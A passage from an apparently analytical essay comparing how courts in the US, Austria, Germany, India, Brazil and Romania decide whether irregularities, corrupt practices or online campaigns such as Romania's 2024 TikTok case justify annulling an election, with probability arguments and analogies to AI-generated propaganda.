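| *Nodar* | 1,417 | 27 | 109 | 62% | 1 in 150 | Yes |
| *Santucci* | 116,057 | 95 | 448 | 61% | 1 in 270,000 | Yes |
| *De Martini* | 5,250 | 62 | 136 | 73% | 1 in 13 million | No |

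The courts followed the share instead of this probability, ordering new elections where the winner needed about 60% of the suspect votes and refusing one at 73%. They ordered a new election in *Santucci* even though the chance of reversal was a few in a million. The two measures differ because the same share is much harder to reach by chance in a larger group. At least 61% heads comes up about 2% of the time in 100 coin tosses, but almost never in 448.

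### When the suspect votes are not a random sample

Judges who looked at the share may have had a point, because illegal votes are seldom a random sample. *Probability in a Contested Election*, a 1978 article reposted on a blog (Downs, Gilliland and Katz, 2012), notes that Finkelstein and Robbins offered random removal as a neutral measure for cases with no evidence that either candidate benefited.

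The assumption that invalid votes split like valid ones fails most obviously when someone organises the illegal votes. In *Merola v. Power* (1969), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, was willing to make that assumption only because nobody had shown that anyone "caused or urged" people to cast invalid votes for the winner.

One person may also have cast many of the suspect votes. In *Ippolito*, 68 of the 101 were the difference between the count on the voting machines and the number of people who had signed in. If these came only from a lever being opened and closed, there were 33 suspect votes and the chance of reversal was well under 1%. If one person cast all 68, they would probably have been for the same candidate, which would have been more than enough to change the result, so the 5% figure does not apply in either case.

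A party may also have chosen which votes to challenge, as happened in *Borders v. King County*. In November 2024 Allison Riggs, a Democratic justice, kept her seat on North Carolina's supreme court by 734 votes out of more than 5.5 million. Her Republican opponent, Jefferson Griffin, asked for about 65,000 ballots to be thrown out, mostly over incomplete registration records. *Griffin vs. Riggs* (2025), a post on a Duke University blog, calculates that removing 65,000 votes at random would reverse the result only about 0.2% of the time. It also gives reasons to suspect that the list was not random, since Republicans had drawn it up and it seemed to include unusually many students. The state's supreme court kept most of the ballots in the count. In May 2025 a federal judge, Richard Myers, barred the state from discarding the others, because that would have changed the rules after people had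 voted. Griffin then conceded.

Removing the challenged votes would have erased Riggs's lead if just 50.6% of them had been hers. If the challenged voters' support for her could typically differ from the electorate's by five percentage points in either direction, the chance of reversal would rise from 0.2% to about 45%. The same allowance would raise the chance in *Ippolito* only from 5% to about 12%. For a large group of suspect votes, the formula removes nearly all the doubt by assuming that the group votes like the electorate, which is usually what the parties dispute.

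Testimony is a poor substitute for the assumption. *Resolving Contested Elections* (Glynn, Richardson and Handcock, 2010) examines how well a random sample of truthful witnesses, drawn from the 1,439 illegal voters listed by the two sides in Washington State, could expose a wrong result. It allows a 5% risk of wrongly voiding a correct one. With 130 witnesses, a court would have at least an even chance of detecting the error only if at least about 62% of the illegal voters had chosen the declared winner. With 1,000 witnesses, the figure was still 56%. Errors are even harder to detect when witnesses refuse to answer, and Michigan's supreme court has upheld their right to refuse.

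### Germany and Austria

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court intervenes only if an error could have changed the distribution of seats. The possibility must be "concrete and not entirely remote" in light of general experience, not merely theoretical. The court also limits the remedy to the places where the error happened. After ballot shortages and long queues in Berlin during the 2021 federal election, it ordered a new vote in 455 of the city's 2,256 voting districts. This avoids the waste in *Denny*, where 44 counties had to vote again because two had received the wrong ballots. A drawback is that voters in a partial rerun know how everyone else has voted.

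Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential runoff of May 2016, although it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with ballots. Alexander Van der Bellen had beaten Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes out of about 4.5 million. Hofer's party complained about how officials had handled postal ballots, and the court found breaches in 14 districts, affecting 77,926 votes. In some places, officials had opened or counted ballots too early or without the legally required observers. The court annulled the runoff because the affected votes outnumbered the margin and the breaches could have influenced the result.

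Removing the 77,926 votes would have erased Van der Bellen's lead only if about 70% of them had been his. Under random removal, *z* would be about 110, so the chance of reversal would be practically zero. But the court was worried that someone alone with the ballots could have altered them, not that ineligible people had voted, and switching 15,432 votes would have been enough to reverse the result. Van der Bellen won the repeat election in December by nearly 350,000 votes, but this doesn't show that the court was wrong to have doubts, because voters had had seven more months to change their minds.

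The court also had another ground. Its president, Grabenwarter (2026), explains in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control* that officials had released partial results before the last polling stations closed, and that these spread on social media with reports that one candidate's victory was "quite certain". The court held that an influence on voters, and so on the outcome, "could not be excluded". It had no estimate of how many people had seen the reports, or how many had changed their vote or decided not to vote. Almost any breach that reaches many voters before a close result would meet that standard.

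### Protection against hidden wrongs, at the price of close races

The best argument for the doubt test is that it removes the reward for hiding a fraud. Breitel admitted that ordering a new election is troubling when nobody has acted dishonestly. He upheld the order because, if people learned that courts overlook irregularities, they would disguise corruption as skilfully arranged "irregularities". Under the outcome test, Pastrick's supporters would have benefited from every witness they kept quiet.

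Losers might still contest every close race, but how many they could void depends on the version of the test. If a million people vote and illegal votes are as common as in Washington in 2004, about 600 votes will be illegal. A court that orders a new election whenever illegal votes outnumber the margin would void any race decided by fewer than 600 votes. A court that asks whether the result would change if 60% of the illegal votes had gone to the winner would void races decided by fewer than 120. A court that requires at least a 5% chance that removing 600 votes at random would reverse the result would void only races decided by fewer than about 40.

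Foley (2007), in *The Analysis and Mitigation of Electoral Errors*, proposes deciding in advance how many errors a voting system may make, and suggests 100 per million votes. When the margin is smaller than that, he calls the result a "statistical tie". The court could then order a new vote, flip a coin or let the result stand. He considers letting it stand no more arbitrary than flipping a coin. His view seems right for honest mistakes, because a rerun between two equally popular candidates may well produce another tie. It is less convincing for fraud, where letting the result stand favours whoever cheated.

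Courts can sometimes remedy fraud without rerunning the election. *Election Redos* notes that some judges, after finding that a campaign took part in the fraud, have presumed that the affected ballots belonged to the other candidate. In East Chicago, moving all 155 invalid votes from Pastrick to Pabey would have made Pabey the winner by 32. On Boehm's count of 100 invalid votes, Pastrick would still have won by 78. The presumption avoids a second vote and discourages cheating, but it makes the result depend on exactly how many bad ballots investigators happen to find.

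To apply the doubt test to an AI-written campaign, a court must first decide which votes to count as affected. In the earlier example, a campaign reached 200,000 voters and its candidate won by 2,000. If everyone it reached counts, the affected votes are a hundred times the margin, but the same would be true of ordinary television advertising. Random removal does not help either, because persuasion is meant to push voters in one direction. The court would have to ask whether the campaign could plausibly have switched the votes of 0.5% of its audience, and it could seldom rule this out in a race that close.

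The test is easier to apply to chatbots and illness, but it produces many false alarms. In the invented example with one million users, doctors counted 110 cases where they expected 100. A regulator that acts whenever it cannot rule out harm would intervene, although doctors would count at least 110 cases about one time in six even if the chatbot were harmless. That error rate may be acceptable for an order to hand over data, but hardly for taking the product off the market.

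## Acting on a serious breach whatever its effect

India's election law contains both the breach test, under which proof that someone broke a serious rule is enough, and the outcome test. The two tests are in neighbouring clauses of the same section, so the law is useful for comparing what a challenger must prove under each.

Section 100 of the Representation of the People Act 1951 lists the grounds on which a High Court must declare an election void. Under section 100(1)(d), an ordinary irregularity, such as counting invalid votes or letting an ineligible person stand, voids the result only if it "materially affected" that result. Under section 100(1)(b), a "corrupt practice" voids the result without any proof of effect if the winner, the winner's election agent or someone acting with either's consent committed it. Corrupt practices include bribing voters, hiring vehicles to take them to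 the polls for free, getting government officials to help with the campaign, and publishing false statements about a rival's character without believing them to be true.

### Votes for a man who should not have stood

In 1952 Vashist Narain Sharma won a seat in the Uttar Pradesh state assembly with 12,868 votes, 1,872 more than the runner-up, Vireshwar Nath Rai. A schoolteacher called Dudh Nath received 1,983 votes, but he had got onto the ballot by claiming another Dudh Nath's entry in the electoral roll as his own. Three voters challenged the result. An election tribunal reasoned that the votes wasted on Dudh Nath exceeded the margin by 111, so there was a reasonable possibility that Rai would have won if Dudh Nath had not stood, and it voided the election.

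The Supreme Court reinstated Sharma. Justice Hasan (1954), in *Vashist Narain Sharma vs Dev Chandra And Others*, held that nobody can predict how one candidate's voters would have divided among the others, and he gave no weight to witnesses who claimed to know. Two tribunals in other cases had concluded that this uncertainty made the election void. Hasan held that the election must stand, because the Act requires the challenger to prove the effect on the result. He admitted that this could be harsh and left the remedy to the legislature. He preferred the English Ballot Act of 1872, under which a court upheld an election if a mistake appeared not to have affected the result, so the winner had to supply the proof.

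This decision is easier to defend on the numbers than on its reasoning. To win, Rai needed more than 94% of Dudh Nath's votes even if Sharma had received none of them, and 97% if Sharma had received all the rest. New York's judges refused a new election when the required share was 73%, so a court using the doubt test would probably have upheld Sharma's election too. But Hasan's rule also covers cases in which a modest imbalance would have changed the result.

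One such case reached the Supreme Court thirty years later. In *Chhedi Ram v. Jhilmit Ram* (1984), the winner led by 373 votes and an ineligible candidate had taken 6,710. If those votes had all gone to the two leaders, the runner-up would have needed only 53% of them to win. The court accepted that the result had been materially affected, although no witness could say where the votes would have gone. It did not extend this approach to every race. In *Sarnam Singh v. Pushpa Devi* (1987), where sixteen candidates had stood, the court thought it unreasonable to guess that one candidate's votes would have gone to the runner-up, and did not accept a "speculative possibility" as proof.

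Courts sometimes infer the effect of a breach when they could measure it. In *I. Vikheshe Sema v. Hokishe Sema*, as published by Legitquest, a High Court judge inferred a material effect from a narrow margin and a large number of void votes. He had turned down a request to have an official examine the ballot papers, exclude the void ones and report the new totals. The official could have counted those totals from the ballots, unlike the preferences of Dudh Nath's supporters.

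### The prime minister's loudspeakers

In the 1971 general election, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won the seat of Rae Bareli by 111,810 votes over the socialist Raj Narain. Wrongdoing would have had to switch nearly 56,000 votes to change the result. Narain challenged her election in the Allahabad High Court on several grounds, and in June 1975 Justice Jagmohanlal Sinha rejected most of them but upheld two. As Chief Justice Ray (1975) recounted on appeal, Sinha found that Gandhi had been a candidate from 29 December 1970 and had obtained the help of government officers for her campaign. One was Yashpal Kapoor, an official who had worked on the campaign. The others included the district magistrate, the police superintendent and two engineers, who had helped arrange platforms and electricity for loudspeakers at her rallies.

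This case would have failed under the outcome test, but section 100(1)(b) did not require Sinha to consider whether the loudspeakers had won any votes. He voided the election and disqualified Gandhi from elected office for six years.

Indira Gandhi applied to the Supreme Court of India to suspend the ruling while she appealed. In *Indira Nehru Gandhi (Smt.) Vs. Raj Narain & Anr* (1975), Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer observed that the findings involved none of the graver offences and were perhaps only "venial deviations", but that the law attached the same consequence to them. He gave the example of a candidate who illegally transports one voter, wins by a huge majority and still loses the seat. "Draconian laws do not cease to be law in court", he wrote, but they should alert the legislature. He granted a conditional stay, under which Gandhi could remain prime minister and address Parliament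 but could not vote as a member or draw a member's pay.

The government declared a state of emergency the next day and jailed many of its opponents. Parliament then rewrote the offences retroactively. A person now became a candidate only on nomination, and help that officials gave in the course of their duties no longer counted. In November the Supreme Court upheld these changes, allowed Gandhi's appeal and declared her election valid.

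Under the breach test, the High Court did not need to answer an impossible question about votes, but its verdict depended on the definition of the offence, and the person it had found guilty led the party that could change that definition. The same danger exists outside India wherever a breach alone is enough for a severe penalty, because anyone who might face the penalty has a strong reason to lobby over the wording of the rule.

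### Waiving the effect and raising the proof of the act

Indian courts require stronger proof of the act when a challenger does not have to prove its effect. In *Razik Ram v. J. S. Chouhan* (1975), the Supreme Court treated an allegation of corrupt practice much like a criminal charge, because the winner could lose the seat and the right to stand again. The challenger must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, and the winner gets the benefit of any doubt. The petition must also set out the facts in detail from the start. A challenger who alleges an irregularity under section 100(1)(d) does not have to meet that standard on the facts, but must prove the irregularity's effect.

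Judges normally hesitate to override the voters, but the Supreme Court of India has justified doing so where a corrupt practice is proven, because the result then "does not echo the true voice of the people". That is often untrue. Rae Bareli's voters, for example, would almost certainly have chosen Gandhi without the officials' help. Deterrence is a better justification. If courts intervened only when a breach changed the result, a candidate who expected to win by 100,000 votes could safely break any rule if doing so gained fewer than 100,000 votes, and the rules would bind only candidates in close races.

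Acting on the breach alone is attractive for diffuse harms because a breach can be easier to prove than its effect. A campaign that pays for vans to carry voters leaves receipts and drivers who can testify, but nobody can reconstruct how its messages influenced 200,000 people. The act can be quite small. According to Koshal (1978), in *Rajendra Singh Yadav v. Chandra Sen And Others*, the Allahabad High Court had voided a state assembly election solely for breach of the ban on free transport for voters.

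The Indian rule would reach some AI-made propaganda without any change. Suppose a candidate publishes a fabricated recording of her rival taking a bribe. The Act covers this false statement about his character if she did not believe it and it was reasonably calculated to damage his chances, whether or not it did. But the challenger must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the recording came from her, her agent or someone acting with the consent of either. If an anonymous supporter or a foreign government made it without that consent, the challenger must instead prove that it materially affected the result. Proving who was behind a synthetic campaign can be nearly as hard as proving its effect, and a candidate who wanted to benefit from one would take care to avoid any link to it.

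### False names on the roll

The disputes over India's electoral rolls in 2025 and 2026 concern a wrong that nobody has been shown to have committed. On 7 August 2025 Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and Indira Gandhi's grandson, alleged that the 2024 election had been stolen in Mahadevapura, an assembly segment of the Bangalore Central parliamentary seat. The Quint lists his figures, which total 100,250 suspect entries: 11,965 duplicate voters, 40,009 fake addresses, 10,452 people registered in bulk at single addresses, 4,132 unusable photographs and 33,692 misuses of the form for first-time voters. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India, had won the whole parliamentary seat by 32,707 votes.

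However, a suspect entry does not always mean a false vote. Some people with a badly recorded address are real and eligible, and a duplicate matters only if someone used it to vote twice. If a third of the entries had led to false votes, nearly all of those votes would have had to go to the winner to account for the margin. If every entry had led to a false vote, about two thirds of the votes going to the winner would have been enough. Gandhi's figures do not show which of these situations, if either, is closer to the truth, and a court would need to know that under section 100(1)(d).

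In any case, it was too late for a court to annul the result. IANS's *Sign declaration or apologise to nation* reports that Karnataka's chief electoral officer replied that only an election petition to the High Court can challenge an outcome. The Act allows 45 days to file one, and that deadline had passed a year earlier. The officer also asked Gandhi to name the voters concerned and sign a declaration under oath. According to Deccan Herald's *Rahul vs EC on vote chori*, the declaration included an undertaking to accept punishment if the claim proved false. Ten days later, Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar gave him a week to comply, or the Commission would treat the allegations as baseless, The Hitavada's *Submit declaration under oath in 7 days* (2025) reports.

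Requiring an oath is a reasonable way to discourage reckless accusations, and an officer about to strike a named person off the roll should want sworn evidence. The Wire's *Can the Election Commission demand an oath from Rahul Gandhi* quotes the Commission arguing that if Gandhi believed his own analysis, he should have no difficulty objecting to specific voters under oath. But the rule the Commission invoked, 20(3)(b) of the Registration of Electors Rules, is part of the procedure for deciding individual claims and objections. Gandhi was alleging a pattern, and the useful response is to check a sample of the 100,250 entries. The News Minute's *Experts question EC demand that Rahul Gandhi file statement under oath* criticizes the Commission for not rebutting his points one by one or opening its own inquiry, and for sending a similar demand to a former minister in Kerala.

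The Commission adds to the difficulty by publishing the rolls as page images instead of searchable text. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to order it to change this, in a case brought by the Congress politician Kamal Nath. Gandhi said his team needed six months to go through one segment on paper. The Commission has the same data in electronic form and could look for duplicates within hours. An authority that asks for names when only it can easily find them has in effect raised the standard of proof without saying so.

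### The Commission's own sweep

The Commission did not hold itself to the same standard when it suspected that the rolls were wrong. In June 2025 it ordered a "Special Intensive Revision" of the roll in the state of Bihar, ahead of an election that November. The last intensive revision there had been in 2003, and the Commission cited urbanisation and large-scale migration since then. It did not have to identify any ineligible voters first. Everyone had to return a form within about a month, and anyone not on the 2003 roll also had to produce documents.

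Chief Justice Kant (2026) writes in *Association For Democratic Reforms & Ors. versus Election Commission of India* that the roll had contained 78.9 million names, and that the draft the Commission published in August left out about 6.5 million of them. The Commission classed 2.2 million of these people as dead, 3.6 million as moved or not found and 0.7 million as registered more than once. The Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the missing names with reasons, and later to accept Aadhaar, the national identity card, as proof of identity. The final roll had 74.2 million names, after officials had added 2.15 million and removed another 366,000. Some of those additions were presumably new voters and some were people the draft had wrongly left out, so the total does not give the error rate.

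The court upheld the revision on 27 May 2026. Assessing whether it was proportionate to its purpose, the court found the measures not excessive and the safeguards adequate. LiveLaw's *'SIR Meets Proportionality Test'* (2026) reproduces the conclusions. A person on the roll is presumed to be entitled to vote, but the Commission may rebut that presumption, and the rules for a dispute about one person do not bind a systematic check of everyone. People in Bihar whom officials wrongly recorded as dead, absent, moved or duplicated can ask a court to review the decision.

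That remedy came six months after Bihar had voted, as Verfassungsblog (2026) notes, and a new government was already in office. It is also individual, which is a poor match for an error that may have affected many thousands of people. A voter who wins her case gets her name back on the roll, but no court will ask how many others in her constituency lost theirs or whether that number exceeded the margin of victory.

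As the revision spread to other states, the court became more critical of how the Commission was carrying it out. Business Standard's *Delhi SIR* (2026) reports a Delhi petitioner's allegation that the Commission had not disclosed the details of 3.3 million notices or the grounds for deletion among 4.7 million names. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026) reports that in October the judges said their May ruling had not approved the "logical discrepancy" category officials were using to flag voters. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* lists challenges from Uttar Pradesh, Kerala, Chhattisgarh, West Bengal and Delhi as still pending.

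Rahul Gandhi and other opposition leaders have filed one of their own, and the court asked the Commission to respond in October (Mohanty, *SC issues notice to ECI on SIR, voter deletions*, 2026). They now want the commissioners themselves to give sworn answers to 48 written questions about who approved the deletions (Roy, *Rahul Gandhi's plea to serve 48 interrogatories on ECI*). They accuse the Commission of making unsupported claims while withholding its files. The court is to consider the Commission's objections on 9 December 2026. It has refused to hear a public-interest suit over errors in Uttar Pradesh's municipal rolls, and told voters to apply for corrections individually (The New Indian Express, *Right to seek correction of electoral roll entry is personal*, 2026).

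The court has thus accepted aggregate reasons when the Commission wanted to clean the roll, but has mostly required individual reasons from people who say the roll is wrong. This has some justification, since the Commission has a constitutional duty to maintain the rolls, while a losing party has a motive to discredit them. But a wrongly deleted voter loses as much as a wrongly included one gains, and neither error is visible in the final count.

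### Brazil's test of gravity

Brazilian courts used to ask whether an abuse of economic or political power had the potential to affect an election. A 2010 statute, the Clean Record Law, requires them to disregard that potential and consider only the gravity of the circumstances. In practice, judges look at how blameworthy the conduct was and how far its repercussions spread. The second factor brings back a question of scale, but reach is much easier to establish than influence, since platforms can report how many people watched a video but not how many it persuaded.

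Under this rule, the Superior Electoral Court removed Fernando Francischini from the Paraná state assembly in 2021. While people were still voting in October 2018, he had falsely announced in a live broadcast that voting machines had been rigged against the presidential candidate Jair Bolsonaro. He was elected with more than 400,000 votes, the most of any candidate for the assembly, but the court did not have to find that the broadcast had won him any of them. In 2023 it barred Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030 because, as president, he had used a televised meeting with foreign ambassadors to attack the voting system. Bolsonaro had lost the 2022 election, so a court applying the outcome test or the doubt test would have had nothing to decide.

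In 2024 the court extended this approach to synthetic media. Its rules on campaign advertising forbid the use of digitally generated or altered audio or video that creates or changes the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person has agreed. The rules class a violation as an abuse of power, for which a candidate can lose their registration or seat. This is a pure breach test for an AI-related harm, since the offence is complete when the campaign uses the material, however many people see it.

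Brazil also differs from India on whose conduct counts. A candidate who directly benefited from an abuse can lose the seat without having taken part in it, although the ban on standing again applies only to those who contributed. The Brazilian rule therefore covers a recording fabricated by an anonymous supporter, which would escape Indian law. But an opponent could also produce a crude deepfake in a candidate's favour in the hope of getting her removed. Indian law addresses that risk by requiring consent. A Brazilian judge has to consider it when weighing the gravity of the abuse, and will need evidence about where the recording came from.

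### Whether gravity can filter out trivial wrongs

Krishna Iyer's example of a candidate with one illegally transported voter remains the usual objection to the breach test. If any violation is enough, an act that influenced nobody may lead a court to cancel the votes of hundreds of thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Large campaigns employ thousands of people and will nearly always break some rule, so a determined loser could search for a violation after every election, however wide the margin. Brazil's deepfake rule has the same defect if read literally, because a campaign would have broken it by animating a photograph of the candidate's late grandmother.

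A gravity test is meant to exclude such cases, and it does so better than a test based on the winning margin would, because it can cover a serious abuse by a landslide winner and excuse a slip by a narrow one. Indian judges have developed a similar approach of their own. In *Karikho Kri v. Nuney Tayang* (2024), the Supreme Court restored a member of the Arunachal Pradesh assembly whom a High Court had unseated for leaving three vehicles out of his declaration of assets. The family had already given away or sold the vehicles, and the court held that the omission was not a substantial defect and that a candidate need not disclose every possession.

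This approach makes decisions harder to predict. Two judges who agree on every fact can disagree about whether a broadcast was grave, much as Justice Boehm feared that Indiana's judges would disagree about whether a scheme had profoundly undermined an election. The vote to bar Bolsonaro was five to two. The discretion also matters more where judges are close to politics, since the decision removes a candidate whom people have chosen and nobody can check it against a vote count. Publishing in advance what makes a violation grave would help. Judges could consider whether the candidate knew of the act, whether it was repeated, how many people it reached, and whether it came too late for an answer, all without estimating how many votes it changed.

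An AI regulator faces a less stark choice because it can impose penalties milder than annulment. India requires near-criminal proof largely because a proven corrupt practice always unseats the winner. A regulator that finds a missing safety test can impose a proportionate fine without the proof needed to justify taking the product away from ten million users. But the breach test gives a regulator no grounds to act against a company that followed every rule and still caused harm.

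## Romania's annulled election of 2024

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of what voters had seen online, mainly on the video platform TikTok. A recount had found no fraud in the ballots. Unlike the judges in the Washington and New York cases, the Romanian judges had no count of suspect votes to argue about.

### From the first round to Decision 32

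Romanians elect their president directly, and if nobody wins a majority, the two leading candidates meet in a run-off. After the first round on 24 November 2024, exit polls put the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, ahead of the centre-right Elena Lasconi. By the next morning, the leader was Călin Georgescu, an independent who opposed NATO and the EU and praised Romania's wartime fascists. The constitutional lawyer Bianca Selejan-Gutan notes in *The Second Round that Wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that his poll ratings had been negligible and that he had not taken part in any televised debate. However, he had received millions of views on TikTok in the last days of the campaign.

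In the official count, Georgescu won 2,120,401 votes (22.9%), Lasconi 1,772,500 and Ciolacu, the prime minister, 1,769,760. Lasconi took the second run-off spot by 2,740 votes.

Three days after the vote, two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round, alleging that rivals had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The court ordered a recount on 28 November and confirmed the result on 2 December. It applied the outcome test in Article 52 of the presidential election law, under which it may annul an election if fraud changed who won or which candidates qualified for the run-off, and it found no fraud. The defence council had already met to discuss intelligence about foreign interference. Selejan-Gutan points out that the judges did not ask for this intelligence and relied on the recount alone.

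On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence, and new complaints followed. On the evening of 5 December the court announced that it would not examine them until after the run-off, scheduled for 8 December. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting, it took up the matter on its own initiative and annulled the whole election process in Decision 32. It told the government to set a new date and left Iohannis in office until his successor took the oath.

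This time the judges relied on Article 146(f) of the constitution instead of Article 52. Article 146(f) gives the court a general duty to ensure that the procedure for electing the president is observed. Both the evidence and the legal test had changed within four days.

### What the intelligence notes alleged

The declassified notes came from the interior ministry's protection directorate, the domestic and foreign intelligence services and the special telecommunications service. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016 and had been almost inactive until 11 November. One user, "bogpr", had paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

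The interior ministry described another campaign in which influencers were paid to talk about the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Commenters under the videos then steered viewers towards Georgescu. The agencies also complained that TikTok had not marked him as a political candidate, so his videos were not subject to limits that applied to his rivals.

The notes were weakest on who was behind the campaign. The foreign intelligence service described Romania as a target of Russian operations and saw similarities with Russian methods elsewhere, but the agencies published no direct evidence that Russia had organised this campaign. They published summaries without the underlying account lists and payment records, so outsiders could not check their claims.

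### What the court found

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the judges held that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the opaque use of digital technology and AI and the misuse of platforms' algorithms. His promotional material lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising. He had told the electoral authority that his campaign cost 0.00 lei, which the intelligence notes contradicted.

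According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*, the judges who annulled the election reasoned that voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unlawful and disproportionate attempts to influence them. They concluded that irregularities had tainted the election throughout. They did not identify a particular AI-generated video or tool, or estimate how many people had seen the unlabelled material or how many votes it had changed.

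Decision 32 therefore resembles the breach test, especially Brazil's version, in which judges weigh how serious an abuse was. But Indian and Brazilian courts must first be satisfied that the abuse took place. On campaign money, the Romanian judges observed only that everyone knows a campaign is expensive and that a declaration of zero "raises suspicions" of a breach. An Indian court would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt that there was a breach and that Georgescu or his agent had consented to the spending. If strangers paid the influencers without his knowledge, his declaration may have been true.

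### The Venice Commission's standard

A week after the ruling, the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission answered on 27 January 2025 with its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*. The rapporteurs declined to judge the Romanian facts, but their general standard is easy to apply to the case.

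The rapporteurs start from the Council's code of good practice, under which a court must be able to annul an election where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". They consider that requiring proof of a changed result would set "too high a hurdle", but that a breach alone is not enough. The irregularities must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result, and the rapporteurs write that their impact on the result matters more than how grave they are in themselves. This is the doubt test with a high threshold, and it conflicts with the approach of Brazil's electoral court.

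The rapporteurs accept that breaches of campaign rules are harder to assess than a miscount, where officials can often say how many votes were involved. They still think courts should be able to act on such breaches, since rules on money and transparency would lose their force if no judge could ever provide a remedy. Because the effect is hard to quantify, a judge who does act should be especially open about method and reasoning.

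The requirements for evidence of the breach are stricter. A court must base annulment on "clearly established facts". The challenger normally carries the burden of proof, but when a court acts on its own initiative there is no challenger, so the court must show what evidence it relied on and why that evidence convinced it that the outcome may have changed. The affected candidates must have a chance to submit evidence and arguments. Secret intelligence can provide context but cannot be the only basis for the decision, because nobody could then verify it. The rapporteurs also warn against treating online success as suspicious in itself, because social media users can generate support for a candidate spontaneously. A judge has to find an actual violation of the rules.

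Iohannis had published the notes two days before the ruling, so Romania's court did not rely on secret documents in the strict sense. But the notes he published gave the agencies' conclusions, which the public could check little better than before. The presidency, now held by Nicușor Dan, has since conceded that the evidence "was incomplete at the time of the ruling" because the judges had too little time to verify it (quoted in Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment of the 2024*). It has also admitted that electoral law had gaps in protecting the right of defence (Pușcaș, 2026, *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

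The court annulled the election on allegations that nobody had yet checked, after a procedure that gave the leading candidate no proper chance to answer. By the Venice Commission's standard, this is harder to excuse than the court's failure to measure the effect on votes, which critics of the ruling usually complain about.

### How many votes it would have taken

The court could easily have calculated how many votes the unlawful campaign would have had to bring Georgescu to put him in the run-off. He finished 350,641 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the campaign had brought him that many people who would otherwise have stayed at home, he would have missed the run-off without it.

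The calculation changes if his extra voters would otherwise have backed someone else. Two candidates had to overtake him to keep him out of the runoff, so halving his lead, as one could in a two-person race, is not enough. If 175,321 of his voters had voted for Ciolacu instead, Ciolacu would have come first, but Georgescu would still have been second, well ahead of Lasconi. The number needed is lowest if the voters would have divided evenly between Ciolacu and Lasconi.

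| What the affected voters would otherwise have done | Votes needed to keep Georgescu out of the run-off | Share of his total |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu | 234,000 | 11.0% |
| Spread across all other candidates in proportion to their results | 281,000 | 13.2% |
| All voted for Ciolacu | 348,000 | 16.4% |
| Stayed at home | 351,000 | 16.5% |

The campaign therefore had to account for between one in nine and one in six of Georgescu's votes, or 2.5% to 3.8% of all 9.24 million valid votes. Even if every voter had seen the unlawful material, it would have had to win over at least one in forty of them, and a larger share of viewers if fewer people saw it. Experiments on persuasion could test whether online messages can do that, but the judges could hardly have settled the question two days before a run-off.

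A much smaller effect could have changed Georgescu's opponent in the run-off. Suppose the unlawful campaign drew 100,000 votes away from Ciolacu and Lasconi together, 51.4% of them from Ciolacu and 48.6% from Lasconi. That difference would have been enough to put Lasconi in the run-off instead of Ciolacu. Article 52 covers the order of candidates for the run-off, so a court could have argued from these figures that the campaign may well have affected the outcome.

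This argument proves too much, as the Austrian court's standard did in 2016. Breaches by the mainstream parties could also have decided a gap of 2,740 votes. Unlike New York's judges, a Romanian court would have had to guess both the size of the affected group and its preferences.

### From 3% to 23%

In November 2026, the presidency replied to a report from the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a nationalist party whose leader, George Simion, had finished fourth in the annulled round. The presidency argued that the court did not need to "sociologically quantify" the influence of a media campaign, because it was enough to establish that the process had been significantly distorted. It added that the distortion had evidently affected the result, since a candidate polling at 3% two weeks before the vote had won the first round with 23%.

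The best argument for this inference starts with the rise from 3% to 23%, which is worth about 1.84 million votes. The unlawful part of the campaign had to cause only between 13% and 19% of that rise to keep another candidate out of the run-off. The notes described a burst of paid and coordinated activity in precisely those two weeks, and it would be odd if so much activity had contributed nothing.

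But the inference assumes that the polls were right. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, because a reading of 3% in a poll of 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about one percentage point. Polls can be wrong for other reasons, for example if a candidate's supporters distrust pollsters and refuse to answer. The exit polls suggest that an error of this kind occurred. They wrongly put Ciolacu ahead of Georgescu, and late persuasion cannot explain that error because they questioned people who had already voted. Exit polls usually leave out voters abroad, which accounts for some of the error. If Georgescu's real support two weeks earlier had been 10%, the unlawful campaign would have had to cause between 20% and 29% of the rise.

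Even if the surge was real, it may not have come from unlawful activity. Georgescu's own videos were popular, and people who liked them were free to share them. Voters may also have left Simion for a fresher candidate with similar views. In October the Constitutional Court had removed another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, from the ballot, which left her supporters looking for someone else. But that happened five weeks before the polls in question, so it can't by itself explain a late jump.

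The rerun in May 2025 is some evidence that the demand was real. The electoral bureau had excluded Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court had upheld the decision, so the nationalist vote went mostly to Simion. He won 41% in the first round, compared with a combined 36.8% for himself and Georgescu in the annulled one, then lost the run-off to Dan, who won 53.6%. If the campaign had merely tricked people for two weeks, nationalist support should have been lower six months later. But anger at the annulment may have brought Simion votes, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have voted in November without the TikTok campaign.

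The presidency's figures show a large and sudden change, which makes it plausible that the unlawful campaign altered the line-up. That may be enough to meet the Venice Commission's wording on effect. It is less clearly enough under Romanian law, because the Commission lists Romania, with Norway, among the states that appear to require that the irregularity more likely than not affected the result. The poll jump has several competing explanations, so it does not show that the campaign probably affected the result.

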